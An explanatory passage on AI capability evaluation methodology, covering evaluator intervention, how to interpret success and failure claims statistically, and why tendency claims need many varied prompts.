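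Standard procedures can't replace all of an evaluator's skill. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that finding the best a model can do may require a person to step in when an irrelevant obstacle, such as a broken website, stops it. Stepping in is practical only for a few tasks, and the person has to judge whether the obstacle is irrelevant. Someone who helps too much will measure their own ability as well as the model's.

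### Reading a claim about a model

One genuine success may be enough evidence that a model can do something, but the reader should still ask how many attempts it took, who picked out the successful one and how much help the model had. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts is useful if a computer can check the answers, but much less useful if an expert has to read all 50.

A claim that a model cannot do something usually means it did not do it in a particular test. If the model failed all 100 of 100 independent attempts, the evaluator can rule out a success rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, but only for that prompt, budget and set of tools. The claim is stronger if several teams with different methods tried hard and failed, especially if the same methods worked on similar tasks. It becomes weaker as people find better ways to use the model, even if the model never changes.

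A claim that a model tends to do something is about averages, so one striking example is little evidence for it. The evaluator needs to test many prompts that resemble real use and should report how much the results vary between them. Someone who compared "please" with "I order you" on a single question could have reported that politeness raises GPT-4o's accuracy by 61 points or lowers it by 63, depending on the question.
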